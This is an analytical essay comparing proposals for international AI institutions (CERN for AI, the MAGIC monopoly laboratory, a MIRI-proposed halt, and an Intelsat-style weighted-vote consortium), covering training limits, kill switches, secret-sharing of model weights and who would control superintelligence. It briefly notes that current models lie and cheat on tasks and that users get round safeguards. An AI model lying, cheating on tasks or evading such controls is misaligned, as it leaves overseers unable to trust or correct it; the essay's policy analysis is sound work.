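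Serious mistakes aren't that rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers got the scrutiny that the top journals get. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though they know lives depend on it. An argument with correct arithmetic may still rest on a bad model or a false theory, so Ord and colleagues would estimate the chance of each kind of error separately.

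*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the objection to CERN. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 review, had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. With the same made-up figures for a flaw, the total risk would still be about one in a million. Once the calculated risk is far below the chance of a mistake, we learn almost nothing from lowering it further.

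The formula doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous, though. Its result depends on the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, which nobody knows how to estimate, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration. If someone had found an error in the white dwarf calculations, the Earth would very probably still have been safe because of Hawking radiation. Ord and colleagues accept that a second, independent argument reduces the unknown part of the risk. Ellis and colleagues offered several arguments, although some of the same physicists had worked on most of them.

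A project building superintelligence would be in a much worse position. Its safety case might also contain a mistake, but no natural process has been producing superintelligent machines for billions of years without harm. If the safety case were wrong, the chance of disaster might be large. This is a reason to have several separate teams check it, and a single merged organisation would have to set up those teams deliberately.

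### The accident of September 2008

The LHC did have a serious accident, though it had nothing to do with black holes. On 19 September 2008, nine days after beams first went round the ring, engineers were raising the current in one section when a faulty electrical joint between two magnets overheated. An electric arc burned a hole in the vessel holding the liquid helium that cools the magnets. Several tonnes of helium escaped into the machine and the tunnel, and the pressure pushed magnets weighing many tonnes out of position. Nobody was hurt.

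The engineers had planned for a helium leak, but a much smaller one, so the relief valves couldn't let the gas out fast enough. Ord and colleagues worried about this kind of flaw in safety arguments, and here it occurred in one about familiar engineering. Crews brought 53 magnets to the surface for repair or replacement, and CERN added more valves and a better system for detecting bad joints.

Beams circulated again on 20 November 2009, 14 months after the accident. CERN then ran the collider at half its design energy for two years because it did not fully trust the remaining joints. It was in a race of sorts with Fermilab, near Chicago, which was also looking for the Higgs boson, a particle physicists had sought for decades. But if Fermilab had found it first, CERN would have lost only some prestige, so it could be careful.

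### What the record can support

CERN is good evidence that governments will keep paying for decades for equipment that none of them would buy alone. It is also evidence that a country can pay a fifth of the budget and accept the same vote as the smallest member. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* concludes that an international body is the best place for research on the risks of AI, and draws lessons from CERN on how to run one.

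CERN's members have never had much reason to cheat. The Higgs boson has no commercial or military use. The most valuable thing to come out of the laboratory was probably the World Wide Web, which began there in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information, and CERN gave it away. So we can't learn from CERN's history whether states would keep sharing a laboratory if one of them could gain a fortune or a military advantage by leaving with its work.

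CERN has also never had to stop anyone from building a collider. A laboratory with a monopoly, such as MAGIC, would need inspectors and penalties, and CERN has no experience of either.

The duty to publish is even harder to carry over. An AI laboratory under CERN's rules would have to make its model weights generally available, including to terrorists and hostile states. An international project could keep CERN's openness for safety research, but not for the most capable models. CERN's voting rule would also be a problem, because the United States would be unlikely to hand over most of the world's best chips in return for one vote out of 25. Forethought's 2026 design follows Intelsat instead and weights votes by contribution.

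### What the proposals would build

The proposals that use CERN's name without proposing a monopoly fall roughly into four groups, which differ mainly in the institution's intended purpose.

**Shared computing for academics.** Koukoulopoulos (2026) proposes publicly funded frontier AI for researchers in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. All academics would get free basic access and could apply for more computing power, much as physicists apply for time on an accelerator. He wrote the post in September, after OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

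His reasons are that researchers handle confidential data and need to know their unpublished ideas won't turn up in someone else's results, that companies reward speed over careful explanation and credit, and that the strongest models are available only to the companies' own staff and collaborators. Julia Stadlmann, a young mathematician, worked for two years to improve a record on the gaps between prime numbers, and AI-assisted efforts overtook her within days. He thinks the European Union and Canada could pay for a public alternative, since Canada has already committed C$2 billion to AI computing over five years.

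This may be the proposal closest in spirit to CERN, which also exists to give scientists equipment that their universities can't buy. But none of the four reasons concerns alignment, and the proposal would add a frontier system without making any existing one safer.

Some proposals for a "CERN for AI" aim to make Europe more competitive. In July 2024 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a European AI Research Council to pool Europe's resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". The Next Web (2024) reported this alongside a think tank's warning that Europe lacked computing power, talent and companies able to build the largest models. Irgens and Hoos, who speak for Cairne, a network of European AI researchers, complain in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's offers under CERN's name fall far short. They want one pan-European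 research centre to restore the continent's technological sovereignty.

Kettmaier (2026), in *Il CERN dell'intelligenza artificiale non è un centro di ricerca*, goes further and argues that the project should be shared ownership of the whole infrastructure, including power supply and chips, governed at local, regional and European levels. These are arguments about who owns AI, and alignment appears in them at most as a hope that European systems would be more trustworthy than American or Chinese ones.

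Jones describes a research centre for AI safety that would probably not control the most capable models itself. It would have its own datacentres and use its standing as a treaty body to negotiate access to companies' models, so that its researchers could compare them in ways no single company can. It would also produce shared tests and auditing tools, which companies have little reason to pay for. Jones uses "safety" broadly, to include bias and other social harms as well as alignment.

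Most of his doubts come from the centre's dependence on the companies. They would decide how much it saw, it would learn about problems late, and it could advise a company to stop but not force it to. Good researchers might prefer to work where the best models are, and moving safety staff out of the companies could leave fewer people inside to notice something going wrong. Some kinds of testing might need a full copy of a model, which could then be stolen from the centre too. He also notes that most of the leading companies are in the United States and China, which makes an international body harder to start now than in the 1950s.

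**A frontier developer.** The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has the most detailed plan. Its 2024 report *CERN for AI*, published under its former name, the International Center for Future Generations, would make trustworthy AI the "core mission". *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a blueprint for an institution that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for datacentres. It compares this with the $80 billion that Microsoft alone planned to spend on infrastructure in a single year. The institution would not have to match the leading companies from the start, but its design should let it advance the state of the art one day.

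Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least a quarter of their proposed laboratory's computing and staff budget for basic research, including work on how models reach their answers and on model designs with mathematical guarantees about what the system can output. Alignment would therefore have funding, which is more than most proposals offer. But the same quarter would also fund work on making models reason more reliably, which tends to make them more capable too. The blueprint leaves open the research question of how to make a system reliable once it is more capable than its overseers.

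The design resembles CERN less than its name suggests. Political representatives of the members would sit on its main board. Their votes would be weighted partly by how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Two boards of independent experts would advise the main board, including a Mission Alignment Board, where "alignment" means keeping the institution to its purpose. Secure in-house teams would do the most sensitive work. The institution would release its models openly at first, license them to approved firms as they became more dangerous, and finally keep the weights to itself.

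Petropoulos and colleagues reject CERN's legal form because a new treaty organisation would take too long to set up. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that combines public and private money. The one that runs Europe's supercomputers was working ten months after the Commission proposed it. Petropoulos and colleagues also take from CERN the idea that members commit to at least seven years of funding, but they misread the treaty, whose seven-year bar on leaving ran from 1954 and expired in 1961.

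The main board would have to approve any significant increase in the scale of the models, which gives it some authority to stop scaling. But its members would also want the economic benefits that are half the reason for the project. The project would not reduce racing either, since it would add another developer at the frontier. Petropoulos and colleagues hope that a good example would start "a race to the top", although rivals could ignore the example.

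| What it would be | Proposal | Would it hold frontier models? | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing for academics | Koukoulopoulos | Yes | Absent from the case for it |
| European competitor | Irgens and Hoos | That would be the ambition | A hope at most |
| Safety research centre | Jones, for Chatham House | Probably not; it would negotiate access | A task, as part of a broader idea of safety |
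| Frontier developer | Petropoulos and colleagues | Eventually | A task, alongside economic aims |

*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects all "CERN for AI" proposals. It argues that the realistic versions would do little for safety, and that the versions that would help, in which all the companies pause and merge, will probably never happen. It proposes that governments first agree on red lines by treaty and then set up a body to verify them. It cites nuclear weapons as a precedent for that order, but the International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

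This is persuasive about the academic and European versions, which were never mainly about safety. It is less convincing about a safety research centre, because it assumes the bottleneck is enforcement and political will rather than research. Aschenbrenner and Hastings-Woodhouse disagree about a great deal, but both think nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent system. A treaty could allow more time to find out, but someone would still have to do the research.

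## MAGIC: a single international laboratory with a monopoly

The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would combine a worldwide ban on frontier development with one exempt laboratory, where researchers could work on alignment without fearing that a company or rival government would overtake them. The critic on LessWrong thought this kind of "CERN for AI" would help but would probably never happen.

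### From the Island to MAGIC

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, proposed something similar in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. Experts could try to build "God-like AI", meaning a superintelligent computer that learns and develops on its own, in a highly secure laboratory called the Island, cut off from outside networks. Trying to build it anywhere else would be illegal, and companies could sell the results only once they were provably safe. Longreads' summary in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) focuses on his appeals to AI companies to cooperate, spend more on alignment and accept some government oversight.

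That June the British government chose Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce, and in October Hausenloy and colleagues published the MAGIC paper. They cite Hogarth's essay only in a list of calls for international governance, but their design has all the main parts of the Island and adds a treaty, a numerical limit on training and a plan for sharing the benefits.

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's three designers, founded ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In the same month, *Taking control* (Miotti 2023), written with Akash Wasil, set out the order in which governments could build the institutions. A leading country, the United States or Britain, would first cap training at home. It would then create a register of large training runs and a way to halt them quickly, and draft a treaty based on its own rules. Miotti hoped that governments would meet to consider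 the treaty six months after Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and that most major AI powers would sign within a year of the summit, but none did.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that ControlAI published in 2024, allows much more time. Its Phase 0 consists of national laws meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep the ban from collapsing under rivalry between states. Researchers don't work out the science of powerful AI that people can control until Phase 2. The plan still has a single development body, called GUARD. A LessWrong commenter described the core idea as a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors and more attention to international stability.

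In all these versions, governments would have to put the ban in place before MAGIC could start. Securing that ban is the hardest political work, and Hausenloy and colleagues set it aside.

### The training limit

The 2023 papers set the limit at 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The limit applies to the total number performed while training a model. Miotti also proposes a lower "danger threshold", above which a company would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Neither paper gives a number for this threshold.

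Enforcement would start with the cloud companies that rent computing power to AI developers, because they already track the size of their customers' training runs. Governments would order them to refuse any run above the limit, and would check one another's compliance. Later, members would keep a directory of AI chips and block exports of chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or cheated. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

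The limit was strict even in 2023, when OpenAI was already selling GPT-4, which outside researchers estimate took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. By 2025, models behind the frontier were also above the limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek's R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Few companies publish figures for their largest models, but the leading models of 2026 almost certainly exceed the limit by much more. Anyone can download R1 and gpt-oss-120b, so a treaty signed now could not remove them from circulation.

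A fixed limit also gets looser every year. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that algorithmic improvements cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. That makes a factor of 27 from October 2023 to October 2026. On that trend, a model trained at the limit today would be roughly as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, slightly more than GPT-4 took. To keep the limit as strict as it was at first, MAGIC would have had to lower it to about 4 × 10²² FLOP by now.

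Both 2023 papers expect MAGIC to adjust the limit for this reason, although *Taking control* gets the trade-off backwards by warning that AGI could emerge outside MAGIC if the limit is too low, when the danger is a limit that is too high. The larger problem is that if the limit keeps falling, it will eventually cover ordinary computers. A government can't monitor everyone's laptop, whereas it can monitor a few dozen datacentres without bothering most people.

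### Who joins, who gets in and who benefits

Any country could join MAGIC, and Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and China leading a first group of members. Many countries would obey the ban, but only a small international team would work in the laboratory. The paper recommends choosing these researchers by expertise, security checks, conflicts of interest and nationality.

The team would be divided into compartments and work on computers with no outside connection, under surveillance and "lifestyle monitoring". Researchers who disclosed secrets could go to prison, and contracts would bar them from similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that governments can keep secrets, because it hid its purpose from 1942 to 1946 despite employing about 130,000 people. But Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design, and the project's compartments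 nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge.

The first benefits would probably come from narrow AI systems for science, like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Once MAGIC had checked that a discovery was safe to release, it could share the discovery with every member at almost no extra cost. General-purpose systems would come later, if at all, and members would need to divide much larger profits. The paper says the division should be equitable but offers no formula.

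Hausenloy and colleagues compare the ban to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But chemical companies could make substitutes for those chemicals. Under MAGIC, countries would be asked to give up the most capable AI before anyone had invented a safe version, which the laboratory would then try to invent.

### Who decides to continue

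MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly build more capable models; otherwise it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

*Taking control* adds that the laboratory could develop powerful systems once "MAGIC researchers and world leaders" had compelling evidence that this was safe. It doesn't say how many leaders would have to agree, or what would happen if the US were convinced and China were not. CERN's treaty, by contrast, specifies the majority needed for each kind of decision. MAGIC's researchers would also judge evidence about their own work, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse's national project would leave that judgment to a separate board.

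MAGIC would also set the limit on everyone else's training, and so decide how large its own monopoly was. Its staff might sincerely believe that the limit should be lowered, but a company that had to close a project as a result would doubt their sincerity.

The plan for stopping a dangerous model is more developed. Officials would watch for danger, have a quick way to raise the alarm, and be able to order a developer or cloud company to end a training run or withdraw a model. Miotti would have them practise every few months, for instance by getting OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes, so they would know how long a halt takes. A reader of *A Narrow Path* worried that the cost would make a company hesitate to shut down its own product. The reader suggested giving the regulator the off switch and letting companies sue for damages over needless shutdowns.

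### What the laboratory would do about alignment

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to move away from models whose workings nobody understands and towards systems with known limits. They mention two approaches:

- "Cognitive emulation" would build systems that imitate human steps of reasoning, so that people could predict what the systems could and couldn't do.
- An "open agency" design would keep a system's model of the world separate from the parts that plan and act.

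The MAGIC paper admits that there is little experimental evidence for safer AI designs, and that none can compete with ordinary models given more computing power. This supports a monopoly, because a company that adopted a safer but weaker design would lose its customers, but it doesn't show that any of the designs would work for superintelligence. The paper also argues that safe human-level systems must be possible because people exist and don't cause human extinction on their own. That argument is of very little help to an engineer trying to build one, and it doesn't apply to systems far more capable than people.

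One suggested method is to find a way to get the same ability from a smaller opaque model, which would be easier to study. But if the technique leaked, someone could use it to make the largest models much more capable. The paper therefore says MAGIC should vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

In *Taking control*, Miotti writes that a developer might have to show how its system reaches conclusions, that the system can't deceive people on its own initiative, and that getting round its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. Miotti calls these illustrations and says experts don't know how to demonstrate safety in this sense.

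MAGIC would address alignment mostly by giving researchers more time. It also favors studying certain designs and forbids continuing without proof of safety. That rule matters more than the choice of designs. Nobody has proved a model at the level of GPT-4 safe, so a laboratory that followed the rule would have to stay at that level until somebody did, which might take decades.

*A Narrow Path* also rules out the shortcut Aschenbrenner relies on, because it would prohibit AI systems from improving other AI systems. One reader objected that this rule would be unpopular and would address few additional dangers. Another thought that the rule, which applies to systems that developers find by mathematical optimisation, would cover nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. Whatever its exact scope, the rule would leave people to solve alignment at human speed, which is one reason to ask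 for 20 years rather than the two Aschenbrenner would accept.

### Whether a plain halt would do the same job

Scher and colleagues propose the same training limit but would let no laboratory exceed it. They consider a joint global project as one of several ways to avoid a race, but reject it because an international body wouldn't know how to align advanced AI any better than a company does.

| | MAGIC | MIRI's proposed agreement |
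|---|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Only in the laboratory | Nowhere |
| Smaller runs | Companies need approval above a threshold still to be set | Coalition must approve and monitor runs above 10²² FLOP |
| Better algorithms | MAGIC lowers the limit as they appear | Countries ban research that advances towards superintelligence |
| Who governs | Member states, by rules still to be written | A council, initially of the United States and China |
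| How the limits might end | The laboratory proves its models safe and expands them | Alignment researchers build up years of success; a globally monitored project might follow |

MAGIC would need nearly all the same inspections as a complete halt, since its members would also have to know that nobody else was training large models. Under the MIRI proposal, intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the chips. Any group of governments that could do all this could also enforce a halt, so verification alone is not a reason to build the laboratory.

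A better reason is that the laboratory would employ people who might otherwise work on a secret project. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the research they would ban. They propose monitoring these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, but MAGIC could hire many of them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments similarly paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge.

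MAGIC could also encourage countries to join by offering them a share in its future discoveries, but a halt offers incentives too. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let only signatories run certain supervised AI systems or own the chips for them. This benefit would be more immediate than MAGIC's.

Advocates of a laboratory would probably be right to argue that researchers need to build a few very capable models, because some alignment problems appear only in them. But Scher and colleagues point out that developers haven't solved much easier problems in existing models, such as stopping users from getting round safeguards, or stopping models from lying and cheating on tasks. Under a halt, researchers could spend years on these problems without training anything larger.

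The laboratory would also make its own ban harder to enforce, because its staff would keep discovering better ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery inside MAGIC would have to stay secret for as long as the ban lasted.

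The agreement to halt has weaknesses of its own. It bans some scientific research, a ban its designers say they would normally oppose. It leaves the chips in existence, so a country that broke the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project succeeding against the danger of abandoning the agreement and racing. Governments that had kept a careful laboratory running would then have more knowledge to draw on than governments that had only inspected datacentres.

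The timing has also become less favourable. Scher and colleagues want the halt to come before AI can substantially automate AI research, since afterwards governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as what they train. Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's merged code, which suggests that this point may be close or already past. MAGIC would have the same problem, because its monopoly covers training but not the use of existing models.

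*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI research agenda (2025), recommends that governments build the ability to halt AI development before they agree to use it. Officials who doubt the alignment problem might still want that ability to deal with terrorism or international crises. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, recommends a more modest arrangement in which companies could still train models above a threshold, under oversight.

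*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a 2024 proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at a Canadian think tank, comes closest to combining MAGIC with a halt. It suggests confining very high-risk AI to an international joint laboratory and banning AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity, apparently even in that laboratory, until sufficient safety measures exist. This seems more sensible than MAGIC alone, because a ban that also covers the laboratory would not depend on its staff deciding when to stop.

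### Trusting the host and relying on one laboratory

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting MAGIC in a neutral place such as Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. But a small host couldn't stop either country from seizing the site, and whichever did so first would have the world's most capable models and perhaps the people who could run them. Each member could hold a kill switch, as in Forethought's design. A government that feared losing control might use its switch at the first sign of trouble, but an unnecessary shutdown would do fairly little harm to a project that is supposed to be cautious.

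The MIRI agreement avoids this problem because it creates no laboratory to seize. The United States and China would each gather their own evidence about the other's chips, so neither would need to trust a host. They would still have to let foreign inspectors into their datacentres, and the proposal accepts that this could leak sensitive information.

A single laboratory could also fail through its own mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research might be inefficient and that many groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress. They suggest that MAGIC could instead be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. Separate laboratories could check one another's safety arguments, but thieves would have up to nine places to attack. Several teams in one building could do the same checking with less risk of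 theft, provided their careers didn't depend on the same director.

It is harder to say who would control a superintelligent system if MAGIC succeeded. Scher and colleagues argue that if a private company built the first one, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. MAGIC would replace them with representatives of many governments, which is an improvement, but if the council couldn't agree, the decisions might fall to whoever ran the laboratory. A halt would postpone the question and give governments time to settle it before the system exists.

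### What Miotti proposes now

By 2026 Miotti was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence without an international laboratory. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published by *Time* on 23 September, urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, his article for the British broadcaster LBC the same month, rejects merely "pacing" development, which the heads of several AI companies had endorsed. Miotti supports the British and American bills against superintelligence and wants each country to ban it at home, make agreements with others, and use Western control of AI chips to verify them.

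The LBC article doesn't mention MAGIC, GUARD or any other joint laboratory. Miotti writes that his plan "does not mean a global regulator" but a coalition of strong countries. MAGIC would have been a global regulator, since it would have set the training limit and certified national regulators. ControlAI has changed what it is asking for, but Miotti's ultimate goal may not have changed. He doesn't reject the laboratory in the article, and governments would have started with national bans under the earlier plans too.

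Miotti's definition of superintelligence has also changed the argument. In the LBC article it means swarms of autonomous AI systems that could outcompete humanity "and which no human can control". By that definition, no laboratory could build it safely. The 2023 plan left open whether people could learn to control such systems, and would have employed researchers to find out. The LBC article does not propose such research.

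## Intelsat for AGI: a US-led consortium with weighted votes

Hausenloy and colleagues left MAGIC's voting rules for governments to write later. In a 2026 Forethought note, the philosopher William MacAskill starts with the voting rules, looking for ones that the United States might accept and that would still restrain it. He takes most of them from Intelsat, the consortium of governments that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites.

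### How Intelsat shared out its votes

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet Union put the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how America could win the space race. One of the ideas he accepted was a global satellite system. The telephone company AT&T was already planning a system, but it would probably have served mainly the profitable routes between America and Europe. The government also wanted to reach poorer countries, to spread American influence and keep them from becoming communist. So in 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company, to build the system with other countries. The President appointed three of its 15 directors. (Rose Hadshar and MacAskill, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, Forethought, 2025)

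American officials kept the negotiations small. They avoided the United Nations because they expected poorer countries to want one vote per country and thought the Soviet Union might cause delay. They dealt with the Europeans as a bloc and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. In August 1964, two years after the law that created COMSAT, the countries signed a temporary treaty, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

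Each member paid a fixed percentage of the costs, estimated at $200 million, and had the same percentage of the votes. The percentages were based on estimates of international telephone traffic, though the Americans got some of their long domestic calls counted too. The United States had 61% of the votes, Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. Hadshar and MacAskill give the American share as 60.1%, which is probably a mistake. Countries that joined later could take at most a combined 17%, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion, so the American share could never fall below about 50.6%.

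The committee that ran Intelsat took ordinary decisions by a majority of the votes cast. On 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the countries in favour needed at least 12.5 more votes than the largest member had. The United States had 61 of the 100 votes at first, so these decisions needed 73.5. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the United States also needed some European support. If the committee had not agreed on some of these matters after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5, and the support of those three allies was enough. Under this rule no country could decide a listed matter alone, however many votes it had. The other members, with 39 votes between them, could decide nothing without the United States. In practice the committee settled most questions unanimously.

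The Europeans accepted these terms because the treaty obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, and everyone expected the American lead to shrink by then, as it did. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), which took effect in 1973, tied each member's investment to its actual use of the satellites and capped any one governor at 40% of the votes. An important decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all the governors except three, whatever their share of the votes. So even with 40%, the United States needed at least three other governors on its side to pass such a proposal or to be sure of blocking one.

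Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, two years later than the treaty had planned but in time to broadcast the moon landing. It had little competition for over a decade, probably in part because the US government barred rival communications satellites from American launches from 1965, and Europe's first launcher, Ariane, didn't appear until 1979. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of the business, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

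### Why Intelsat, and where the comparison fails

Hadshar and MacAskill chose Intelsat because they expect people to use AGI mainly for commerce, whereas the Manhattan Project built a weapon and CERN does basic science. They think it belongs beside those two models, but don't claim it is clearly better. Their main evidence is that the United States chose partners even though it could have built the system alone. A network imposed on other countries would have been poor propaganda, and those countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them.

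Intelsat also changed the choice of satellite technology. AT&T favoured satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky, so its system would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler stations. AT&T's technology was more developed and would probably have produced an international service sooner.

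This part of the history best supports the safety claim. A consortium chose a design that suited its members' aims over the quickest one, and an AI consortium might do the same by insisting on models whose reasoning people can read, as OpenBrain does for Safer-1 in *AI 2027*. But the government's engineers knew how a geostationary satellite should work, while nobody has a design for a superintelligent system that they know to be safe.

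Satellites were also much easier to share than AGI would be. Intelsat could not provide special services for military purposes, and armed forces launched their own classified satellites. A government could not separate AGI's military uses as easily, since the same model might plan deliveries for a factory or an army. The 1964 treaty also let members use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, except those for rockets, which could carry warheads. An AI project would probably have to extend that exception to its most important product, the model weights.

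A reader who commented on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a project with many member countries might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the project undesirable. Hadshar and MacAskill had suggested limiting full access to a few founders. They admit that governments have much less experience with AI than they had with telephones and satellites, and they leave open whether an international project is a good idea. They also ask whether anyone could enforce the members' promises once one member had gained a decisive advantage. Intelsat's history is no guide here, because telephone satellites could not have given any member that kind of advantage.

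### The plan of January 2026

MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which play essential roles in the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes most of the world's best chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China is more likely to join later. Taiwan could still join as an ordinary member under the name "Chinese Taipei", as it did at the World Trade Organization.

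MacAskill would like the other democracies to form a coalition first and then negotiate with Washington. The project would issue shares:

- The United States would buy 52%.
- The other eight founders would buy 15% between them, an average of just under 2% each.
- Countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't train frontier models without permission or attack members, would get 10% even if they never joined. Half would go equally to each country and half by population.
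- Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, which would help to pay for successive training runs. Only governments could vote.

Countries in good standing would also get cheap access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would exclude everyone else from trade in AI.

The project would own the models but hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. It would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside it, and inspectors would have to confirm that the model would not be able to automate much of AI research. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

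The idea behind the exception, according to a companion note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. That would give companies less reason to oppose the project, but the note leaves open whether it is technically possible, because a model trained to be very good at programming and mathematics would probably be good at AI research too.

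Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to the kill switches, but MacAskill thinks the United States might not accept this. In a footnote in Forethought's newsletter edition, he suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy those.

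The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them so that at least six of the nine founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. The same footnotes mention Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method for doing this with a key. The project would treat the key as a number, *s*, and choose a random curve:

y = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder would get one point on the curve. Six points are enough to work out the whole curve, including *s*. Five points are consistent with every possible value of *s*, so five founders who pooled their points would learn nothing about *s*.

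This would protect stored copies of a model. But chips have to decrypt the model's weights to run it, and half the chips would be on American soil. Unless the hardware hid the weights from whoever controlled the building, American officials could copy them once the founders had unlocked them for use. A government that seized a datacentre might also be able to disconnect its kill switch before it was used.

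### Working the votes

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could pass or block them alone. Forethought says this is deliberate. It argues that allies could secure most of the benefits of an international project by having a real say in only a few decisions, and that leaving the rest to the United States would keep bureaucracy down.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States would therefore need five other founders and about 14.7 more percentage points of the vote, which is nearly everything the other eight founders have. The founders would hold 67% in total, just enough to decide without anyone else, but if one average-sized founder voted against, the others would need support from later members. Any four of the eight smaller founders could block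 a major decision with only about 7.5% of the shares.

These sums assume that every share carries a vote, and under the plan many would not. Companies and individuals could not vote at all, and nobody would have bought the 23% when the project started. The plan doesn't say clearly whether the 10% set aside for countries in good standing would carry votes. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board. Even India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get only about 0.9% from the reserved shares if every country qualified. If the project counted only the shares that could vote, the American position would be much stronger:

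| Shares that can vote | Total voting shares | US share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 52.0% |
| The founders' and the reserved 10% | 77 | 67.5% |
| The founders' only | 67 | 77.6% |

In the second and third cases, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes by itself unless the voting shares added up to more than 78. That would require other governments to buy more than 1 of the 23 points for sale if the reserved shares carried votes, and more than 11 if they didn't. It might never happen if companies bought nearly all of the 23 points.

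The rule about founders would then be the allies' only protection, but the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes. This is probably an oversight, since the main text states the rule twice. Under the draft as written, though, the United States could have enough votes from the start to release a model's weights or amend the treaty without any ally's support.

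Intelsat's 1964 formula would fix the problem by requiring the largest member's votes plus a set number more to pass any major decision. The United States could then never pass one alone, no matter which shares carried votes.

### What safety would follow

The draft treaty lists more major decisions than the main text does. Its list covers which company to hire, when to deploy a model or release its weights, which countries are in good standing, and limits on the model's specification (the equivalent of the Spec in *AI 2027*). The specification should, for example, prevent a model from being loyal to any one country or person.

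Having the member governments choose what the AI should value is a serious protection against power concentration, because a superintelligent system that obeyed only the President would make their votes pointless. But the developers would still have to make the AI hold those values. If they couldn't, it might not follow what the governments had agreed.

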